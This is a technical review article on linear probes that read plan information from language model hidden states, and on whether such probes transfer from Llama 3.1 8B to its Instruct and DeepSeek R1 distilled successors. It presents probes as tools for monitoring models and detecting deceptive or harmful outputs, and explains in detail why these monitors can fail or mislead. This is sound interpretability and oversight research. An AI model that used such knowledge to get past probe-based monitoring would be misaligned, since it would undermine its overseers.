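# Plan Information in Language Model Hidden States and the Transfer of Probes Between Models

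## Hidden states, linear probes and the models compared

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. Researchers train probes to detect properties such as false statements, deceptive answers and harmful requests. Some probes are trained to detect *plan information*, which is information in the activations about output the model has not yet written, beyond what can be predicted from the text so far. Such a probe would let someone monitoring a model anticipate where an answer is going before the model writes it. But each probe is trained on one model, and developers replace their models every few months, so it matters whether a plan probe relies on directions specific to its original model or on something the replacement shares. The closest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B,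 an open model from Meta, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it.

### Hidden states, layers and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction to every token's list, using that list and those of earlier tokens, and adds the correction to the list. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

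A *hidden state* is the vector of numbers in the residual stream at one token, after one layer. Meta's technical paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for the 8B model. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector of length one in that space. Directions are useful because a property is usually spread over many of the 4,096 numbers, and the right weighted sum recovers it. The simplest way to find a direction is to average the hidden states for each of two classes of texts and subtract one average from the other. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) does this with safe and unsafe prompts and calls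 the result the safety direction.

The choice of layer makes a difference. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve mathematics problems in numbered steps, took the hidden state just before each step marker, and trained probes to tell the steps apart. Step 1 was easy, with accuracy above 0.99 at every layer. Step 5 was harder: at the first layer accuracy lay between 0.58 and 0.77, depending on the version, and it passed 0.90 only after layer 6. (These probes read how far the model has got in its answer, which the text so far may already reveal. That is progress information, and it should not be confused with a plan.)

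### How a linear probe works

The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score, w·x + b, counts as a "yes". A probe for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,097 learned numbers, compared with eight billion in the model.

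Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 had to predict whether the model would go on to answer yes or no:

| Hidden state x | What the model goes on to answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | yes | 4 |
| (2, 2) | yes | 1 |
| (2, 1) | no | 2 |
| (1, 2) | no | −1 |

With zero as the cut-off, the probe gets three of the four right. Its mistake is (2, 1), which scores 2 although the answer is no.

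*AUC* measures the same performance without a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains four yes–no pairs, and the yes case scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If b drops by 10, every score turns negative and accuracy falls to a half, but the AUC stays at 0.75. AUC is therefore useful for comparing a probe across models, where all the scores may shift together, but a high AUC on a new model doesn't guarantee that the old cut-off still works there.

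Moving x in any direction at right angles to w leaves the probe's score unchanged. For example, adding (1, 2) to the first hidden state in the table gives (4, 3), and the score is still 4, because (1, 2) is at right angles to w. A space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions like this.

Comparing two probes, or the same property in two models, requires a measure of how closely two directions agree. The *cosine* of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For w = (2, −1) and another weight vector, (1, −2), the dot product is 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 0.8 and the angle about 37°. The new vector still ranks the four hidden states in the same order as before, despite this seemingly large angle. With b left out, their scores are 1, −2, 0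 and −3, and the AUC is again 0.75.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.8 is a strong resemblance. In real hidden states, though, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine. Using raw values from one Qwen model, Tsatsos got cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the split of the prompts, which is a good reason to rescale the coordinates before comparing.

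### Training and testing a probe

Training a probe means finding w and b from labelled examples. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns the score into an estimated probability and adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit the labels. In work on harmful requests, for example, Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens at one layer, rescaled each coordinate so that none dominated just by being large, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

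With 4,096 weights and only 450 examples, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, so its performance on its training prompts means very little. A better test uses prompts left out of training, preferably of a different kind. Tsatsos sorted the set into eight groups, each pairing safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, holding out each group in turn. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23.

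The average AUC on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.908. The best *text-only baseline*, a classifier that gets the text but no hidden states, used short sequences of letters and reached 0.728 on the same groups. So the hidden states provided information that simple patterns in the wording did not, at least on this set of prompts.

### Three models from one set of weights

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The 8B model has a base version and an Instruct version. The base version has only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token, on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, according to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card. Meta made the Instruct version, which is the chat model, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer.

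The remaining member of the family is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a very large model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, along with six smaller models. DeepSeek made each smaller model by fine-tuning an existing open model on text from the R1 project, most of it long written-out reasoning (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A model made this way is an *R1 distillation*.

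The training set contained 804,745 samples. About 600,000 were worked solutions, nearly all in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from a partly trained version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and filtered out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some of these came from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. The usual description, "800k samples curated with DeepSeek-R1", is therefore slightly imprecise.

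DeepSeek fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on this set for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning stage. At an average of 5,355 tokens per sample, one pass is roughly 4.3 billion tokens, so even three passes amount to less than a thousandth of Llama's pretraining text. The fine-tuning still had a large effect on the model's behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled model solved 89.1% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while Meta reports 51.9% for its own Instruct version on the larger benchmark from which those problems come. The two companies tested differently, so the gap is only a rough indication of the effect.

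DeepSeek also trained four base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) on the same samples. The sixth distilled model, with 70 billion parameters, started from a Llama model that Meta had already tuned for chat, so the comparison is less clean.

The Llama 8B family is well suited to studying the transfer of probes between models. All three models share one architecture, so their hidden states have the same size and their layers line up one to one. The Instruct and distilled versions both started from the base model's weights, so any differences from the base come from later training. The three models also split text into tokens in the same way, so a researcher can give them exactly the same input. DeepSeek's model card mentions slight changes to the tokenisers of its distilled models, but Tsatsos found that every test prompt,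 entered as raw text, produced identical tokens within each family. Sun and colleagues used the same three Llama models and kept the problems, prompt format and decoding method fixed so that only the training differed.

The R1 distillations are also useful for testing probes because distillation changes the model quite a lot. A *successor* is any model made by further training a given base, and some successors barely differ from their base. Tsatsos examined several made from the base by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activations for a given prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. A probe could hardly fail on these models, so they were no use as a test. For the R1 distillations, the cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96.

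However, models in one family share a starting point, so successful probe transfer between them is weak evidence that probes would transfer between models that different companies trained from scratch. Only tests on separately trained models can show whether they do.

### Why reuse a probe, and what a failure would mean

Reusing a probe saves work. Without reuse, every new release requires labelling a new set of examples, extracting hidden states and fitting a new probe, and each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. Making a new probe takes more work for plans than for harmful requests. Labels for harmful requests can be reused because they depend on the request, but labels for plans depend on what the model goes on to write, so someone has to run the new model and label its output.

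Reusing a probe depends on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, which is that a successor represents the property similarly enough to the base model that a fixed linear classifier still separates the classes. The opposing claim is that plan directions are model-specific. As usually stated, this claim conflates a probe trained on one model failing on another with the two models representing plans differently, though neither implies the other.

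The four hidden states in the table show how a probe for one model can fail on another that holds the same information. Suppose another model stores the two numbers in the opposite order, which can easily happen because separate training does nothing to align the models' coordinates. The original probe then gives the yes cases scores of −2 and 1 and the no cases scores of −1 and 2. Its AUC drops to 0.25, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the probe's two weights brings the AUC back to 0.75, because the information is all still there.

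A probe can also predict the plan by detecting a *correlated feature*, such as the topic or difficulty of a question, rather than the plan itself. If both models represent topic similarly, a probe that detects topic will transfer well between them, even if their representations of what they are about to write have nothing in common.

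## What counts as plan information, and what probes find within one model

A probe can appear to detect a plan when it only detects the topic, an instruction in the prompt, or how many steps the model has finished. Excluding these cases requires a fairly strict definition of plan information. The published results also require careful reading, because research groups use "planning" for findings of very different strength.

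### Four things called a plan

In some studies the plan is a specific future word. When a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", choosing correctly between "a" and "an" depends on information about a word it hasn't written yet, "accountant". Rhyming couplets are a longer-range example, since the rhyme that ends the second line comes several words after the line break.

In other studies the plan is a global attribute of the coming answer, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps or the option the model picks. A plan can also be a sequence of future actions, like the stops on a route or the commands a software agent will run. This is closest to the everyday meaning of "plan", and a probe for it has more to recover: the actions and their order.

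Progress information, such as the step number that Sun and colleagues detected with probes, concerns what the model has already written, although it is easy to mistake for a plan.

### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a property is *decodable*, meaning a probe predicts it from hidden states better than chance on examples left out of training. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat decodability as sufficient evidence of planning. They conclude that the model is planning its response if a probe on the prompt's hidden states makes non-trivial predictions about the response.

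Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think it is too generous to treat a probe's success at predicting later tokens as evidence of planning. They give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task requires no planning.

A stronger claim is that the information is present before the text reveals it. This is the standard for plan information, and testing it requires a text-only baseline as well as a probe. The model computes each hidden state from the text so far and nothing else, so strictly speaking, a hidden state can't contain anything that the text doesn't. Someone with unlimited time could do the model's arithmetic by hand and find out what it was likely to write. The claim therefore has to be that a probe can get more from the hidden state than some particular, limited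 reader can get from the text, and it is only as strong as the reader chosen. A classifier that counts letter sequences, for example, is easier to beat than one built on a second language model.

A separate claim is *causal use*, meaning that changing the information in a hidden state changes the model's later output accordingly. The usual test is *activation patching*, in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output shifts towards the first's. In *steering*, a related method, the researcher adds a direction to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

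Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if the model's representation of a future word has two causal effects. It must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits the word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the lead-up doesn't depend on that representation. In "an accountant", the article does depend on the planned word, because "accountant" takes "an" rather than "a".

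### A probe and a prompt that says "be brief"

Suppose half the prompts in a data set end with "be brief", and the model answers those in about 50 tokens and the rest in about 400. A linear probe on the prompt's last hidden state will separate short answers from long ones almost perfectly, but so will a text-only baseline that checks for the word "brief". Answer length is decodable from the hidden state, but this isn't evidence of plan information, because the probe is detecting the instruction.

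A model can causally use the information a probe reads even if that information isn't plan information. The model has to carry an instruction forward somehow to follow it, so copying the hidden state from a "be brief" prompt into another prompt may well shorten the answer. The model would then be using information that was already available in the text. A claim that a model uses a plan therefore needs evidence of both causal use and plan information.

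A fairer test would use only prompts that say "be brief". Their answers still vary, perhaps from 20 to 90 tokens. If the probe ranks the answers by length better than the text-only baseline does, that is evidence of plan information about length.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered a natural version of this problem in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained probes to predict the length of a model's written reasoning from its first hidden states. The predictions were unreliable on most of their 12 tasks. The apparent exceptions were Parity, in which the model decides whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and Subsum, in which it finds the largest sum that a subsequence of a list can have. In both, the model works through the input item by item, so longer inputs lead to longer reasoning, and a probe can succeed just by detecting the length of the input.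 The predictions were poor on Cycle, in which the model decides whether two points in a network are connected. There, the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the points, which can't be inferred from the length of the input.

### What hidden states predict about a whole answer

Dong and colleagues tested probes on the widest range of attributes. They gave prompts to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to the four corresponding base models. Each model always wrote its most probable next token, so each prompt had exactly one answer and one label per model. The probes had to predict that label from the prompt's hidden states, computed before the model wrote anything.

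| Attribute of the answer | Data sets | Where probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | middle layers |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | middle layers |
| Animal introduced into a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | late layers |
| Option chosen after an explanation | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | late layers |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | all but the first few |
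| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | CREAK, FEVER | all but the first few |

Dong and colleagues used nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units, and searched over both the width of the probe and the layer of the model. The probes could decode all six attributes to some degree, and did better on chat models than on base models. Probes trained on one data set kept some of their accuracy on the other data set for the same task, for example when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true length, and most of the chat models did only slightly better.

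Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment. They took the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked each model to continue with a sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and guessing among four animals would score about 0.25. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

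However, random guessing is a weak baseline. A duck is a likely character in a story that opens beside a pond, and a classifier that reads only the opening sentence could pick up on that. The two attributes that concern correctness are even more doubtful, because models get hard questions wrong more often and a probe could score well by detecting difficulty. Dong and colleagues reply that the signals build up over the layers instead of being present from the start, which they take as evidence of learned computation and not just statistical correlation. This is evidence against the idea that the probes merely pick out individual words, but it does little to rule out topic or difficulty, which a model also needs several layers to work out.

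Dong and colleagues also applied the trained probes for the animal and for correctness at later points in the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by local word-by-word writing and then a return of the plan. At least part of the pattern could also arise because a probe trained on hidden states at the end of a prompt may fit those in the middle of an answer less well, and because the text contains more evidence of what the probes predict by the end.

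Xu and colleagues' results are much less favourable to long-range planning. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model they had trained with reinforcement learning on the 12 tasks themselves. They treat the smaller model as an upper limit on how much planning one might find. Their probe compresses a hidden state to 256 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result and passes it through the model's own output matrix. They trained it to predict the final answer from every point in the reasoning.

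On Parity, the probe stayed near chance (0.5) until the model had finished counting. In the specially trained model, the probability it gave the right answer rose from 0.51 after the second-last digit to 0.97 after the last one. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point. Similarly, on Cycle, the probe found the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop. By then a careful reader could also work out the answer from the text, so the probe's late success is weak evidence of plan information.

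On simpler questions, from CommonsenseQA and the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, the probe's accuracy instead rose well above chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a rough gist of the answer, because on almost every task the early probe was less accurate than the model was when it had to answer without written reasoning. Such a signal can be useful even if nobody has shown that the model uses it. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, they cut the reasoning short and had the model answer directly. This let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, but on none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

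The same probes were also tested on predicting the next eight tokens of the reasoning. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell with distance after that. The probes could predict further ahead only on tasks like Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed template and the text so far already makes the next tokens easier to predict.

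### Reasoning length in the R1 distillations

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger length signal in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, the study closest to the models of interest here. They used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and R1 distillations built on Qwen. They fitted a linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's reasoning, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The problems came from MATH, which sorts mathematics questions into five difficulty levels, and they held back a tenth of them for testing. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 in models ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

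They then tested whether the model uses this information. For each of the four harder levels, they averaged the hidden states and subtracted the average for the easiest level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were longer for harder problems. Adding the mean of these vectors to the hidden states generally made the model reason for longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter, while the final answer stayed about the same length. Subtracting it also made the marker that closes the reasoning more likely, which seems to be part of the mechanism.

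Something in these hidden states affects how long the model reasons, but it's less clear that this is a plan about length. The vectors are constructed to separate hard problems from easy ones, and a model that represents difficulty might just be slower to stop on hard problems. The regression achieved a correlation of 0.84 across all five difficulty levels for one of the distilled models, but that can't distinguish between the two explanations. It would be more informative to know how well the probe ranks problems *within* one level, and how much of the difficulty a text-only baseline can detect.

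Difficulty may also explain why Xu and colleagues found so little. A rough sense of difficulty is much more useful on a set of problems that runs from very easy to very hard than on a set of problems of similar difficulty. The models and probes differed too, so this is only a guess. Sheng and colleagues say they focused on Qwen models and did not explore other model families, so their result can't be assumed to hold for the distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B.

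### Do models use what the probes find?

Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result causally. They paired each story prompt with one that had led to a different animal, then copied the hidden states of the second prompt's last token into the first at every layer. If those hidden states determined the animal, the story should have switched to the second prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and most stories kept their original animal.

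This doesn't rule out a plan, because the patch left the earlier tokens of the prompt untouched, and the model could have worked out the original animal again from the opening sentence. But the hidden states the probe read had little effect on the choice of animal. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the text before the animal tends to be generic. Almost any animal can be "small" and "curious", so the model doesn't need to tailor the earlier text to a fox.

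Rhyming couplets allow a cleaner test, because it's easy to change the rhyme and see whether the second line changes to match. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used linear probes and activation patching on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, and tested them on another 200.

At the line break, probes for the largest models predicted the rhyme well, even though it was eight tokens away on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequency. The line-break probe also beat a probe on the first token of the second line, by a margin that grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Llama-3 models up to 8B, the gap was not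 clearly different from zero.

Some of this signal is not plan information, because the rhyming sound is already clear from the first line. If that line ends in "fright", a reader can predict that the next will end in a word like "night" or "light". Only the choice between such words could count as a plan that isn't already evident from the text.

To test whether models causally use plan information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran a model on the first line, replaced a hidden state with the corresponding one from the second, and counted how often the completed couplet rhymed with "fear". They did this at the rhyme word and at the line break. The table gives results for some of the models, with the hidden states at all layers replaced together.

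| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |

Only Gemma-3-27B makes substantial use of the information at the line break. In layer-by-layer patching, changing the rhyme word works in the early layers and largely stops working around layer 30, where changing the line break starts to have an effect. The effect peaks at layer 33, where 63% of couplets switch to the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. Each figure rests on only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast with the other 13 models is too large for that to matter much.

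Ma and Rui note that attention may copy information about the rhyme word to the next token whether or not anything later depends on the copy. This could explain why the rhyme can be decoded at the line break in a model that doesn't use it there. Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen3 suggests that the larger models instead retrieve the rhyming sound near the end of the second line, by attending back to the end of the first, so they would not need a copy at the line break.

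Hanna and Ameisen could also redirect the rhyme in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by suppressing the features for one rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for another. About 40% of the second lines then ended in the new rhyme. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this is forward planning without much backward planning.

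### Planning that grows with scale, task by task

The clearest case of backward planning is the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested it on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. To analyse the internal computation of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as accounting.

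All the models could produce "a", the more common article. Only the 14B model reliably produced "an" where it was correct, in more than 80% of cases, and the two smallest models never produced it. Inside the 14B model, features for the upcoming noun were active before the article and activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the noun features made "an" less likely. Where a model had got the article wrong, multiplying the noun features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the model produces "a" by default.

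The features for a noun such as "accountant" evidently influence "an" through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared. A direct link between two words that often occur together therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the influence.

The same models did well on some tasks and badly on similar ones. Those with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly in sentences such as "now there is 1 dog", whereas smaller ones could do the subtraction and still write "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where the noun determines whether "el" or "la" comes first, no model produced "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few features for the coming noun. They conclude that planning ability grows with scale but develops piecemeal, with no single circuit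 for every task. If so, finding a plan representation for one task is weak evidence that the same model has one for another.

### Can a probe do the planning itself?

A long-standing objection to all work with probes is that a flexible probe can learn a mapping that the model itself never computes. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the model goes on to answer yes if they are equal and no if they differ. The yes cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the no cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 here, but a probe that can multiply the two numbers has an AUC of 1. Because the probe does the multiplication itself, its success is no evidence that the model had combined the numbers yet.

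Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, press this objection and propose doing without probes. They train a separate network to compress blocks of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes, without showing it any labels. Then they count how often each code for the prompt occurs together with each code for a later token, and calculate the *mutual information* between the two:

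I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) · p(b) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the codes are unrelated, and one bit if each side has two equally common codes and they always match.

They applied the method to small models they had trained themselves, partly on a path-finding task in which the plan is a sequence of actions. The prompt lists the links in a network, and the model has to write out a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each network has two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second intermediate stop than with the first, which fits working backwards from the goal. They also shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model didn't take as with the decoy, compared with 1.45 times as much on longer routes. On an artificial grammar, where each word depends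 mostly on its neighbours, the shared information fell to about a fifth within ten tokens.

The objection still partly applies to mutual information. In the example with two numbers, the hidden state and the answer share one full bit of information, even though the model hasn't multiplied the numbers yet. The results also depend on what the compression keeps, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within a single experiment. The method also doesn't test whether the model causally uses the information.

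Another reply from defenders of probes is to keep the probe simple. Ma and Rui, and Sheng and colleagues, used linear probes, which can only take weighted sums. Dong and colleagues point out that their nonlinear probes stopped improving at only around 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the attribute. This is weak reassurance, because two hidden units are enough to solve the example above. Interventions are a better answer, since the outcome of a patching experiment doesn't depend on what a probe has learned.

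### When a probe transfers and the mechanism does not

Information can be decodable from a model's hidden states without being used causally, so a probe could transfer between two models that produce their rhymes differently. For example, a rhyme probe trained on the line-break hidden states of Gemma-3-27B could easily predict Qwen3-32B's rhymes well, given a fitted map that puts Qwen's hidden states into the same coordinates, because the rhyme is decodable at the line break in both models. Yet overwriting the line break changes the rhyme in most of Gemma's couplets and hardly any of Qwen's.

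How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Editing the hidden state to change the output works on one model and fails on the other. A probe used only to predict the output may work for a while, but in Qwen the signal at the line break predicts the rhyme only because both depend on the last word of the first line. If later text led the model to abandon the rhyme, the probe would still predict it.

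The same thing could happen between a model and its successor. Further training might leave a signal decodable while changing whether the model uses it, and a high AUC on the successor would not reveal the change.

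## What "model-specific direction" can mean

A plan probe trained on one model can fail on another for several reasons, and in most of these cases the second model still has the plan information. The remedy depends on the reason and ranges from resetting a threshold to abandoning the probe.

### Four reasons for a failed transfer

The two models may represent the property in the same way but use different coordinates, so the numbers in their hidden states are arranged differently. In the earlier example, one model stored its two numbers in the opposite order.

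Further training may have rotated the direction that separates the classes, even though the two models' coordinates correspond, as one would expect between a base model and its successor. *Rotation* here means the angle between the two models' directions, measured in common coordinates.

The property may be at another layer, or its scores may have a different scale or threshold. Bakker and Louizos (2026) note in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that the most useful depth for a probe varies with the model and the task. A threshold problem is easier to miss because if further training adds the same vector c to every hidden state, every score shifts by w·c and the AUC stays the same. Tsatsos saw something similar when moving harmful-request probes from the base models to the R1 distillations. On a second set of prompts, the AUC changed by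 no more than about 0.04, but the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, depending on the family, and 38% to 68% on the distillations.

Finally, the target model may not represent the property at all. For instance, Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the upcoming noun when Qwen3 models had to choose a Spanish article, so a probe for that noun might have little to detect.

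Three tests help tell these cases apart: unchanged transfer, mapped transfer (which first puts both models' hidden states in common coordinates), and training a new probe on the target model.

| What differs | Unchanged transfer | Mapped transfer | Probe retrained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | near chance | works | works |
| Direction, in shared coordinates | AUC falls as the angle grows | recovers much of the loss, if the inputs used to fit the map vary in the property | works |
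| Layer | often fails at the original layer | works between matching layers | works at the right layer |
| Scale or threshold | AUC holds, accuracy falls | AUC holds, but the cut-off may need resetting | works |
| The property is absent | chance | chance | chance at every layer |

For plan information, "chance" should mean the score of the text-only baseline, because a retrained probe could score well above 0.5 just by detecting the topic. A retrained probe can also miss a property that is present if there are too few labelled examples or the model encodes the property in a way that no linear probe can detect.

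Successful mapped transfer is more conclusive. Suppose a matrix M maps the target's hidden states into the source's coordinates. A source probe with weights w then gives a target hidden state x the score w·(Mx), which equals (Mᵀw)·x, so the mapped probe is itself a linear probe on the target. If it works, the target's hidden states must contain a direction that predicts the property. Failed transfer doesn't show that the target lacks such a direction, because Bakker and Louizos found that transfer through shared coordinates can fail even when a probe trained on the target decodes the property well.

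The labels for a plan depend on what each model writes, so a length probe has to be scored against the target model's own answers. Otherwise it could appear to work while still predicting the source model's behaviour.

### The coordinate argument

Separately trained models normally have different coordinates, because a transformer never uses the individual coordinates of its residual stream directly. Each block reads the stream through one matrix, does some computation, and writes the result back through another. In the notation of *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), a block adds W_out σ(W_in x) to the hidden state x, where σ stands for whatever nonlinear computation occurs between the two matrices.

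Now take an *orthogonal* matrix Q, which turns or reflects the whole space without changing any length or angle, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Then change the model as follows:

1. Multiply every token's starting vector by Q, so that x becomes Qx.
2. Replace each reading matrix W_in with W_in Qᵀ. Applied to Qx, this gives W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, so the block receives the same input as before.
3. Replace each writing matrix W_out with Q W_out. The stream then becomes Qx + Q W_out σ(W_in x), which is the old sum multiplied by Q.
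4. Compensate in the final matrix, which turns the last hidden state into scores for the vocabulary, by multiplying it by Qᵀ on the same side as in step 2.

The models discussed here also apply RMSNorm to the hidden state before each block. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned *gain*. Q doesn't change the root-mean-square size, but the gains would interfere with the rotation, so they must first be folded into the reading matrix that follows. This leaves the computation unchanged.

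*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the altered model is equivalent to the original for every choice of Q. It compresses models by choosing rotations that concentrate most of the variation in some of the coordinates, then deleting the others. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on the paper's test tasks. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters. Its loss changed much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

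A probe has to change along with the coordinates. In the rotated model the hidden state is Qx, and the weights that give the old score are Qw, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. For example, a quarter turn sends the hidden state (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the weights (2, −1) to (1, 2). With b = −1, the new weights give the new hidden state a score of 4, the same as before the rotation, while the old weights give it −6.

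The two models produce identical outputs for every input, and every step of their computation corresponds, so it would be strange to say that they represent plans differently. Yet a probe trained on one will usually fail on the other. Separate training does nothing to align models' coordinates, so if a probe trained on one model fails when applied unchanged to a separately trained model, that is almost no evidence that the two represent a plan differently.

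Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a partial converse. If two models have final hidden states of the same width and give the same score to every vocabulary token on every input, their final hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map, which is a change of coordinates. This holds provided that the hidden states and the output matrices use all the available dimensions. If the output scores include added constants, the map may also shift every hidden state by a fixed vector. The exact result doesn't extend to the middle layers, where Dong and colleagues' probes for answer length did best. Real models never agree on every input, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree.

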